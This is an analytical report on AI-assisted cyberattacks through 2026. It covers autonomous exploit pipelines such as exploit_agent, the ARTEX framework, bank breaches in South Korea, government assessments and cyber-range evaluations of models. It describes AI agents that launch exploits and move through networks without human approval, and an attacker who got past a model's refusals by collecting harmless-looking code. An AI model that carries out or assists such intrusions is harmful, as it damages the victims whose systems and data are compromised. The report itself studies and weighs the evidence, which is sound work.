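In November 2026, Google reported that it had found a system called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. The system used several models, some running on the operator's own computers. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human approval. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls it the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating all these steps to gain access to organisations.

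Help Net Security reports that a Russian comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot", and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims, but *exploit_agent*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, notes that Google hasn't established how many victims there were or shown that all the data came from exploit_agent. Some of it could have come from ordinary break-ins, because the server also contained scripts for guessing passwords.

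| Case | Suspected flaws | Confirmed in testing | Used on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass, May 2026 | One | The vendor fixed it, but no lab test by the criminals is known | No known victim |
| GTG-10007 | More than a dozen in one month | Several in a security product | Attempts on government appliances, no reported success |
| GTG-50029 | One | The hacktivist built a test environment | At least four websites |
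| exploit_agent | Known flaws, number unpublished | Unpublished | Exploits launched, number of break-ins unknown |

### Why n-days are easier for models

exploit_agent went after n-days, while the other three cases involved flaws that were new. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* gives Google's explanation of why attackers find AI more useful for n-days. Someone looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program for a flaw that may not exist. For an n-day, the model has much less to read, mainly the old and new versions of the code and the maker's notes, and the changed lines tend to point straight at the flaw.

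A patch also reduces false alarms, because the model has less code to check. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, two of them flawed, and a model detects every real flaw but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound pieces. Searching the whole program would produce about 100 false alarms along with the two real flaws. If a patch changed only ten pieces, one of which contained the flaw, the model would find it and raise a false alarm for about one such patch in eleven. The patch also provides a simple test, because an exploit that works on the old version and fails on the new one probably uses the patched flaw.

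The disadvantage of an n-day is that it loses value as people install the update. If half of the remaining vulnerable servers get the update every week, the share still open after *t* days is:

share still open = 0.5^(*t*/7)

An attacker who needs one day to write the exploit would find 91% of the servers still vulnerable, 3.6 times as many as an attacker who needs 14 days (25%). Even attackers who already had the skill to write exploits could therefore reach more victims by writing them faster.

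The clearest example of this speed involved PaperCut, an Australian program that offices use to manage printers. In August 2026, after two of its flaws became public, security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker was targeting hundreds of organisations, probably using AI to help write the exploit and choose targets. Hindustan Times reports that within minutes of entering one company, the attacker controlled the most powerful account on its network.

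A four-day turnaround doesn't prove that attackers used AI, though. Attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software just as quickly earlier in the year, and Google didn't report any use of AI in its published account of that case.

AI may also help attackers keep a larger stock of n-day exploits. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published exploits worked. Google thinks the resulting stock would be impractical to manage without AI.

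Writing an exploit a week sooner gains an attacker very little if the target machine will never be patched, because the exploit will keep working. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, told reporters that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in an October cyberattack were older models that no longer received patches.

### What Google's counts show

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 with those from the first eight months of 2026. The monthly averages for all exploited flaws and for zero-days come from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The high-risk averages are calculated from the totals of 28 and 75 in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

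| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| The rest, presumably n-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

N-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws per month, or 60%. This agrees with Google's view that fast exploitation of high-risk flaws drove the growth "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026).

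The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, when Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) puts the number at 22. An average of 11 over eight months makes about 88 in total. Without August, it would be:

(88 − 22) / 7 = 9.4 per month

So a single month accounts for about half of the increase over 2025. The yearly totals had also varied considerably before that, with 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Still, the count has clearly gone up, since 88 in eight months is almost as many as in all of 2025.

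The counts don't show that attackers' use of AI caused the rise. Defenders also search for flaws with AI, and every flaw they disclose becomes a possible n-day. Disclosures of all kinds more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. An AI research agent called Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. In that case, defenders' use of AI made an exploit easier for attackers to obtain.

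Changes in detection could have the same effect on the count. If attackers used 20 zero-days every month and investigators discovered 40% of them, the count would be eight. If investigators got better and discovered 55%, the count would rise to 11 without any change in the attackers' behaviour. Google acknowledges that its zero-day figures may miss some exploitation and can change as investigators discover past incidents.

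The monthly totals are also small enough that one burst of attacks or a vendor's disclosure schedule can easily change them. ITPro quotes Google's warning that attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Public records have no standard label for flaws that AI found, so they are hard to separate from the rest. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google describes the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

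Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that zero-days rose so little either because models aren't yet good enough to find many important ones, or because attackers are finding them with AI and keeping them secret. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many security researchers are also using AI to look for zero-days. But GTG-10007's activity suggests it is still possible. In one month, the group's workflow produced more possible zero-days than attackers worldwide exploit in an average month, which is 11 by Google's count. Most of the group's findings may have been false, but it kept its working exploits private, so some could be missing from the counts.

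### Exploits that do not work

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online, but they didn't work, and most were probably written with AI. Help Net Security reports that the security community had to check each one, because any of them could have been real. If 300 of them took half an hour each (both numbers are invented), checking them would take 150 hours of skilled work.

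Nobody knows how many of the people who wrote this code were attackers. Some may have been researchers in a hurry or people who wanted attention. So the flood of code is better evidence of how easy it has become to write something that looks like an exploit than of how often attackers fail. It also suggests that testing has become a larger share of the work, because a model can produce the code quickly but somebody still has to run it against the right version of the software with realistic settings. GTG-10007 kept a lab for this, and the criminals in the May case apparently didn't test well enough.

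An attacker who doesn't mind failing can test exploits on live websites, which is roughly what exploit_agent automated. Vanderlee told Information Age that wider reach will probably make up for lower success rates. An exploit that works on 5% of 1,000 websites gets into 50, while a well-tested one that works on 60% of 50 websites gets into 30.

This reasoning applies better to n-days than to zero-days. An attacker loses little when an n-day exploit fails, because the flaw is already public. A failed zero-day attempt may reveal the flaw to a defender and lead the vendor to patch it, and the attacker would then lose a rare exploit. Attackers with valuable zero-days therefore still have good reason to test them carefully in private.

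### Intrusions that needed no new exploit

Exploits began 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 casework, so doubling only those intrusions would raise the total by 32%. If AI let every operator handle twice as many intrusions, regardless of how they began, the total would double. Nobody has measured either effect, but the difference between them is a good reason to take Anthropic's emphasis on the whole attack seriously.

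The case reports are consistent with this. Anthropic lists stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing as the methods attackers used in the 2026 hacking cases it reported. Most of these attackers probably had enough ways to get in but too little time, like the four groups that CrowdStrike investigated.

However, the attacks that investigators can explain may not be typical. Investigators can trace a login made with a stolen password, but a victim may have no idea how an intruder got in through an unknown flaw. Counting intrusions also gives a breached shop the same weight as a breached ministry, though the ministry is more likely to have strong authentication and up-to-date software. GTG-10007 concentrated its research on security products and network appliances, which stand between attackers and well-protected networks.

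A shortage of exploits can still limit attacks on such targets. A large intelligence service may already employ people who write exploits, so AI would mostly save it time. A small but skilled team without such specialists could gain more, because AI might let it reach targets it couldn't reach before. GTG-10007 is the closest known example. Whether any of the new flaws it found got it into a government network is important, but Anthropic reports only attempts.

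## Government alerts and assessments

Almost everything known about GTG-10007 and the other attackers with new exploits comes from companies. Governments can check these accounts. They publish alerts, which report observed attacks and usually include advice for defenders, and assessments, which judge how a threat will develop, often from secret sources.

### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued a FLASH, a short public warning, about ARTEX, the offensive agent framework used by Storm-0940 and others. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the malicious use to at least August and lists ten targeted sectors, from banking to law. It describes two campaigns. One stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and the other was the ConnectWise compromise. The FBI gives no total number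 of victims and, as International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* points out, names no breached hospital or government department.

The most useful part is a table of attack steps. Attackers got in through leaked VPN settings, weak administrator passwords, web services that required no login, and trusted connections from a partner's systems. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who notes that no vendor can patch a password left in code that the victim's own staff wrote. Such mistakes aren't in any public list of flaws, so somebody has to examine each website to find them. An agent could save an attacker a lot of that work, although ordinary scanners also find some of them.

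Once inside, attackers catalogued more than 110,000 users, computers and other entries in a Windows network's directory. The table's row on lateral movement lists only attempts to reach the servers that control logins, and security software blocked those attempts. But another row includes the theft of a master key for a network's logins, so at least one intrusion probably got further.

The FBI also says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets. Neither of the two campaigns is good evidence for this. Storm-0940 is an experienced state-aligned group, and iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the attacker in South Korea combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents, which suggests at least some skill.

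### Where the FBI got its figures

Most of the alert's headline figures come from outside the FBI. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* attributes to Microsoft the claim that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI also cites Microsoft for its figure on ConnectWise's customers. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, credits the count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles to Censys, a company that scans the internet, though the summary of Censys's *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026) gives 1,465. Some of those consoles may belong to legitimate security testers.

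Microsoft had reported attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, but the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to that many. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes the same passage as referring to "attempted sign-ins", so the FBI may have corrected the alert. According to iAfrica, Huntress identified at least 162 compromised tenants, about 7% of the number attempted.

The three hours reported by both Microsoft and the FBI are a single measurement. Suppose a company investigating an ordinary attack has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that AI carried it out. If an agency investigates independently with the same error rate, the chance that both make this mistake is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the agency just repeats the company's conclusion, the chance stays at 20%, however many other agencies repeat it too.

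The table of steps might be new evidence, because the FBI cites no sources for it. But one entry describes attackers looking for computers without CrowdStrike's protection, so some of the table may come from a CrowdStrike customer. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI also asked for information about campaigns that used the tool, so it was still gathering evidence.

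Amazon's report from the same day is a better second source. Its decoy systems recorded agents, probably running on ARTEX, looking for credentials to AI models. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for more searches. Amazon could observe this directly, but said it couldn't verify the agents' reported results elsewhere.

The FBI does publish its own evidence in other cases. Its *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which nine other agencies co-signed in October, draws on several FBI investigations of Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, and the hackers it supports. The hackers attacked organisations on several continents with scanning tools, botnets and manual exploitation. The executive summary doesn't mention AI, and the eight flaws it lists have catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023. Large campaigns against old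 flaws evidently don't require a language model, so the fair comparison for ARTEX is with attackers who already had this kind of automation.

### Investigations in South Korea

South Korean authorities had more direct evidence. After the first bank reported a breach on 30 September, regulators found the attacker's internet address at seven financial firms. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that investigators also found traces of ARTEX on a server they believed the attackers had used. The attackers mostly avoided the banks' core networks and probed systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents.

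Officials were cautious at first about the role of AI. The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports that the chairman of the Financial Services Commission said only that he could not rule it out. According to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, another official told AFP that the use of ARTEX was "highly likely". Five weeks later, the FBI presented the use of ARTEX as a fact. CrowdStrike had published its own findings on the attacks by then, so the FBI's greater confidence may have been justified.

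The FBI's figure of 67,000 people was also out of date. It matches the early count for seven firms, but by 14 October the regulator had counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records (The Korea Times, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). The FBI may have left out the later cases because the regulator was still investigating whether the same group was responsible.

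The regulator also inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them (23%). Common problems were missing patches, unsupported systems, weak authentication and no round-the-clock monitoring. Because the inspections covered the whole sector, not just the firms attackers chose, they are useful evidence of how many easy targets there were.

The banks were slow to detect the break-ins. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that detection took about 15 hours at Shinhan Bank, 42 at Hana Bank and 68 at KB Kookmin Bank. If a break-in took three hours with AI, an attacker working five times more slowly would still have finished by about the time Shinhan noticed. Speed may therefore have mattered little at any one bank, but it would have mattered more for attacking many firms before they could warn each other.

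### A gang before and after heavy AI use

A police case in Seoul allows a closer comparison of the same attacker with and without AI than any of the company reports. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that seven suspects allegedly broke into about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026 and stole 8.2 million records. The alleged ringleader began using generative AI heavily in August 2026, and police say this greatly expanded the operation. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) adds that police suspect the gang of using AI tools against 60 of the targets.

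If all 60 of those attacks happened after the heavy use began, the monthly rates would be:

September 2025 to July 2026: 30 organisations / 11 months = 2.7 a month

August to mid-October 2026: 60 organisations / 2.5 months = 24 a month

That would be a ninefold increase. But the gang may have used some AI earlier. If 20 of the 60 attacks came before August, the rate would have risen from 4.5 to 16 a month, or about three and a half times. The ringleader may also have become better with practice or found a group of easier victims. A bigger team probably doesn't explain the increase, because police had caught six of the seven suspects by the end of September.

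The ringleader was a self-taught hacker who had worked as a penetration tester, so the case is better evidence that AI eased a shortage of labour than that it replaced missing expertise.

People still handled part of the extortion. An accomplice allegedly recruited callers through Telegram to phone and text victims' employees and press for payment. The gang demanded 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations, an average of about $7,200 each. The published accounts don't include the amount it collected, so it is unclear whether faster hacking brought in much more money.

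In its annual report in October 2026, Australia's cyber agency called AI "the defining force" in cyber threats over the past year (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*). The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity, 80% more than the year before. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

### What Britain expected

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two assessments of AI's effect on cyberattacks, in January 2024 and May 2025. Both combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. They use fixed terms for probability, from "remote chance" through "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "likely" and "highly likely" to "almost certain".

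The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It also estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each step of an attack. On its scale, "uplift" falls between "moderate uplift" and "significant uplift". The middle class of attacker includes companies that sell hacking services to states.

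| Attack step | Most capable states | Other states, organised crime | Less skilled attackers | What investigators later saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Common in 2024 as questions to chatbots, and from 2025 as scans run by models |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift | Widespread use, but phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16% |
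| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift | Malware development in 67% of the accounts Anthropic analysed |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift | In only 6.5% of those accounts, but part of the main espionage and extortion cases |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift | Models extracted and sorted data in those cases |

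The NCSC's forecast for exfiltration has proved the most accurate. It reasoned that models could help attackers find the valuable parts of stolen data by summarising it quickly, and Claude did this for both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 in 2025.

The NCSC seems to have underestimated how much AI would help with lateral movement, which it expected to keep depending on human expertise. Within two years, Claude was helping both of those attackers move through networks. But the agency had assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and it correctly expected more advanced uses to come after the start of 2025. It was also forecasting uplift, or how much AI would improve attackers' capabilities, while the last column mostly shows that attackers used AI, not how much it helped them.

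The NCSC expected less skilled attackers to gain the most in phishing, and forecast moderate uplift for ransomware. The clearest known case of AI supplying skill that an attacker lacked, however, is GTG-5004's ransomware. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a beginner whose phishing emails improve is much less likely to appear in a case report than someone who sells ransomware.

The 2024 table also has no row for orchestration, which Anthropic later found was missing from ATT&CK too. A forecast made step by step can be roughly right in every row and still leave out the effect of running all the steps at once against 30 organisations.

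### The forecast to 2027

By May 2025, the NCSC's emphasis had moved to exploits. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted research into flaws and exploits. It also judged that AI would almost certainly help threat actors exploit known flaws, and would highly likely help with zero-days, but only for skilled actors who could adapt models or build their own.

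The first of these forecasts fits the PaperCut attacks and exploit_agent, both of which turned recently disclosed flaws into working exploits. The second seems too narrow about who would benefit, because the hacktivist GTG-50029 exploited a new WordPress flaw with help from an ordinary commercial model.

The NCSC also expected skilled criminals to sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would help novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists, though "from a low base". ARTEX spread faster than this forecast suggested because its developer gave it away.

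The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The known cases are mostly consistent with this. Unit 42, for example, described an attacker who directed a DeepSeek-based agent through Telegram. The agent found targets and launched attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. Google's forecast of fully autonomous attacks between February and May 2027 contradicts the NCSC's assessment only if "to 2027" includes that year.

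These assessments are more independent than the FBI's alert because of when they were published. The NCSC published the first one three weeks before OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed the five state groups, and the second three months before Anthropic's report on GTG-2002. The NCSC can't have taken its judgements from those publications, although companies may have shared some of the evidence privately. Because the intelligence is secret, outsiders can't tell which forecasts came from observed attacks and which came from general reasoning about what language models do well.

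## What the reports cannot show

The NCSC's readers have to trust evidence they can't see, and published evidence also has gaps. AI developers, security companies and governments each see only some attacks, choose which to describe, and rarely know what the attacker would have done without AI. These gaps weaken some claims about bottlenecks much more than others.

### Notable cases and typical ones

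Companies tend to publish their most interesting cases, and an invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for misuse. In 50 of them, or 5%, the attacker let the model act inside victims' networks. The developer publishes 80% of those 50 cases but only 2% of the other 950:

published cases in which AI acted: 50 × 0.80 = 40

other published cases: 950 × 0.02 = 19

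share in which AI acted: 40 / (40 + 19) = 68%

A reader who took the published cases as typical would overestimate the share by a factor of almost 14. Selection can also create an apparent trend. If the developer had published only 20% of the 50 cases the year before, the share would have been 10 out of 29, or 34%. The share would then seem to have doubled in a year, although only the developer's choice of which cases to publish had changed.

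The same caution applies to Anthropic's September 2026 report. AI executed or orchestrated most of the hacking cases it describes, but this doesn't show that most attackers have overcome a shortage of skilled operators.

Anthropic picked unusual cases, Microsoft investigated attacks on its customers, and CrowdStrike found attackers who had left their servers open. In all three sets, attackers mostly relied on stolen credentials and known weaknesses. This finding is more reliable because it appears in cases selected in such different ways. But all three sets over-represent attackers whom somebody noticed, so they could all miss stealthier attackers with their own zero-days.

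### Work on other models

A developer's records cover only its own models. The hacktivist GTG-50029, for example, had agents compare findings from several models, so Anthropic probably saw only part of the work. Infosecurity Magazine describes a campaign against organisations in Taiwan in which agents divided up the research, ranked possible ways in and tried another when one failed. The researchers never found out which model the agents used. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has a record of it.

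Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far in a simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model released in November 2025. GTG-1002 was running its espionage campaign on Claude two months before Opus 4.5 came out. By mid-2026, a similar group could probably have done similar work on an open-weight model it ran privately, provided it could build the harness.

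If attackers use private models for some steps, one developer's counts will understate how often they delegate those steps to AI. Suppose 100 attackers delegate both malware writing and lateral movement to AI. All of them use Claude for the malware, but 70 switch to a private model for lateral movement to hide their victims. Anthropic would then count 100 accounts for malware and 30 for lateral movement. Nobody knows whether attackers switch like this, so it is only one possible reason why only 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic analysed used Claude for lateral movement.

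Developers also have limited knowledge of what happened to victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could control the current from electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this as the attackers' claim, and criminals have reason to exaggerate during an extortion attempt.

Combining records from several sources helps. NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, again combines secret and public sources. But combining sources helps less when several of them repeat one company's finding, as happened with the FBI's alert on ARTEX.

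### The missing attacker without AI

Anthropic can observe some of the harm done with AI, but to judge uplift it also has to estimate what the same attacker would have done without AI. None of the company reports follows one attacker both with and without it.

The police case in Seoul comes closest, because the gang was active before its ringleader began using AI heavily. But a comparison of before and after also picks up everything else that changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang goes from three break-ins a month to 12 after adopting AI. Over the same period, a similar gang without AI goes from three to six, because a flaw in a common product has become public. The first gang would presumably have reached six as well, so AI doubled its total and didn't quadruple it:

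12 / 6 = 2

In practice, a good comparison gang would be hard to find, because the criminals who adopt AI first may also be the most ambitious.

The number of targets is a poor substitute for this comparison. GTG-10007, the group that included students in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its automated workflows probed governments around the world, but Anthropic found that all its hands-on work was against victims in China. The fifty therefore range from organisations that an agent merely scanned to ones that the operators attacked manually.

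Sometimes it is easy to guess what an attacker would have done without AI. If the ransomware seller GTG-5004 couldn't write encryption without Claude, the seller would have had no ransomware of their own to sell. It is much harder to estimate how much difference AI made to experienced groups such as GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates, who would have attacked somebody anyway.

### Attacks and refusals that nobody counts

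No source counts every attack, including the failures. Some of the better national figures come from the NCSC, which received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It gave support in 337 of these cases, and 80 were nationally significant. These totals include only attacks reported to the agency, and they don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

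Without the number of attempts, it is hard to tell what AI changed. Eighty serious incidents could come from 8,000 attempts with a 1% success rate or from 80,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate. If AI moved attackers from the first situation to the second, it would have saved them a great deal of labour per attempt without causing more serious incidents, which would mean that labour was not the bottleneck.

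The reports also leave out refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on tests that try to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI assembled the prompts for these tests, so the rates don't show how many real attackers asked for help with a particular step and were refused.

The number of accounts that asked for help, including those refused, would help explain why attackers still do a step themselves. Suppose a model helped 50 of 1,000 accounts with lateral movement. A count of the accounts that got help would be 50 whether 60 or 500 had asked. If only 60 had asked, there was little demand for help, but if 500 had asked, demand was high and the safeguards were probably holding many attackers back.

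A count of refused requests could also mislead because one person may ask 40 times. Counting people and recording whether they later finished the task would be better. The Russian-speaking developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report was refused several times but still collected enough harmless-looking code to continue.

Complete totals sometimes exist for part of a single campaign, such as Microsoft's count of Storm-0940's failed password guesses, but they provide no information about other groups.

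### Changing detectors and uncertain names

Guru and colleagues used their findings from the 832 accounts to improve Anthropic's detection systems, which now screen more closely for the techniques associated with high risk scores. This is sensible for catching attackers, but it will make the next count harder to compare with the first.

Anthropic could correct for much of this by running the old detectors alongside the new ones for a while. If the old ones find 40 cases in a month and the new ones find 60, the extra 20 come from better detection. Analysts could then multiply the earlier counts by 1.5 before looking for a trend, as long as attackers hadn't learned to avoid the old detectors.

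Attribution is also uncertain. Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. TrendAI (2026), the security business of Trend Micro, found that rented malware and shared tools also make attribution harder.

Identifying bottlenecks requires knowing how skilled the attackers were and how many worked together, but seldom their nationality. GTG-50029's 42 targets are impressive for one hacktivist, but if three people had shared the work, they would have averaged 14 each, and the apparent saving in labour would be much smaller. An experienced hacker who uses a public framework may also be mistaken for a beginner made dangerous by AI. The questions someone asks a model, which developers can see, are probably better evidence of skill than their choice of tools.

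A report can misidentify an attacker and still show how they used AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TrendAI found a suspected Chinese actor using Claude Code for reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement on a victim's network. TrendAI had only low confidence that this was the group it calls Earth Lamia. But even if it was somebody else, an attacker had delegated those steps to Claude Code.

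### What the publishers gain

Security companies profit when customers worry about AI, and most of the firms behind these reports sell protection against it. AI developers have an incentive to exaggerate because they benefit from looking capable and vigilant, but they also have a reason to leave out cases that make their safeguards look weak.

Claims can also grow stronger as other organisations with a stake in the subject repeat them. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, ranks models by their offensive ability and urges the United States to speed up AI offence and defence. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes GTG-1002 as a campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI". Read alone, that phrase understates how much the campaign, by Anthropic's own account, still depended on people.

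Governments also have an interest in how attacks are described. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later. The label may well be accurate, but it could cover anything from a translated phishing email to an intrusion run by AI agents. It is also less embarrassing for the government than admitting to an old weakness, if there was one.

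None of this makes the claims false, but findings that outsiders can check deserve more weight, as do admissions that don't help the publisher.

### Testing whether a model can do the step

Controlled tests can help explain why so few of the attackers Anthropic counted delegated lateral movement to AI, because the testers know exactly what a model attempted and where it stopped.

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. The attack on one of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The April results are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the December results are from its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

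| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
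| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished every completed run |

Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have improved less than the observed doubling suggests.

Small improvements can also have large effects in a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would succeed at about 96.3% of individual steps, and one that finished 60% would succeed at about 98.4%:

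0.963^32 = 0.30

0.984^32 = 0.60

Real steps aren't equally hard, but the calculation shows why an operator who occasionally helps a stuck model could be valuable. Fixing one failed step may save a whole attack, so a test without human help can underestimate what the operator and model could do together.

The tests suggest that weak models were part of the reason for the low count of lateral movement. Anthropic's 832 accounts cover March 2025 to March 2026. Opus 4.6, which averaged half the steps, came out in February 2026, so most of the attackers had weaker models. However, GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 used Claude to move through networks in 2025, so lateral movement was possible with enough direction or a good harness. AISI also points out, in its study of open-weight models, that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better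 harness might help a model keep to a plan, while a lack of hacking skill calls for a better model or a more skilled operator.

Guru and colleagues also found relatively few attempts to manipulate cloud services. AISI staff spent two weeks using various models to look for misconfigurations in a cloud platform and found several real problems. Recent models can evidently help with at least some cloud work, so if some attackers still don't use them for it, the models' lack of ability is a poor explanation.

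### What Zero Energy adds

AISI's April tests used a weakly defended network, so they didn't show whether a model could break into a better defended one. Zero Energy is a simulated research company with separate networks for its offices, management and research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The models had to gain control of the research network's Windows systems, and they devised new techniques in the process.

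Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run.

These results make it less plausible that people have to do the work inside a network because models lack the ability. But AISI tested that ability under favourable conditions. It had the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows protection for stored credentials turned off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

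Above all, nobody was defending the network. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. If a team had a 50% chance per day of noticing and stopping the attack (an invented figure), a run of median length would escape detection this often:

GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.5^(15.4/24) = 64%

GPT-6 Astra: 0.5^(42.6/24) = 29%

The perfect record would disappear even if the models were just as good at hacking. The models might also work more quietly if they had information that someone was watching, which would raise these numbers.

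Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security reports that AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

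Attackers also don't use every ability that models have. Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones by April 2026, but none of the hacking cases that Anthropic disrupted through August involved it. Someone with a working administrator password has little need for original research into Windows security, even if a model can do it well.

A different test bears on the supply of exploits. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, had models look for new flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were:

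| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This may be chance, but it may also mean that tasks experts find difficult aren't always difficult for a model. If so, the steps that used to hold human attackers back are an unreliable guide to what will hold AI back. The elite challenges, the most difficult level, are the exception so far, since neither model solved any of them. Attackers who need exploits of that kind probably still need human experts.

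### Which claims survive

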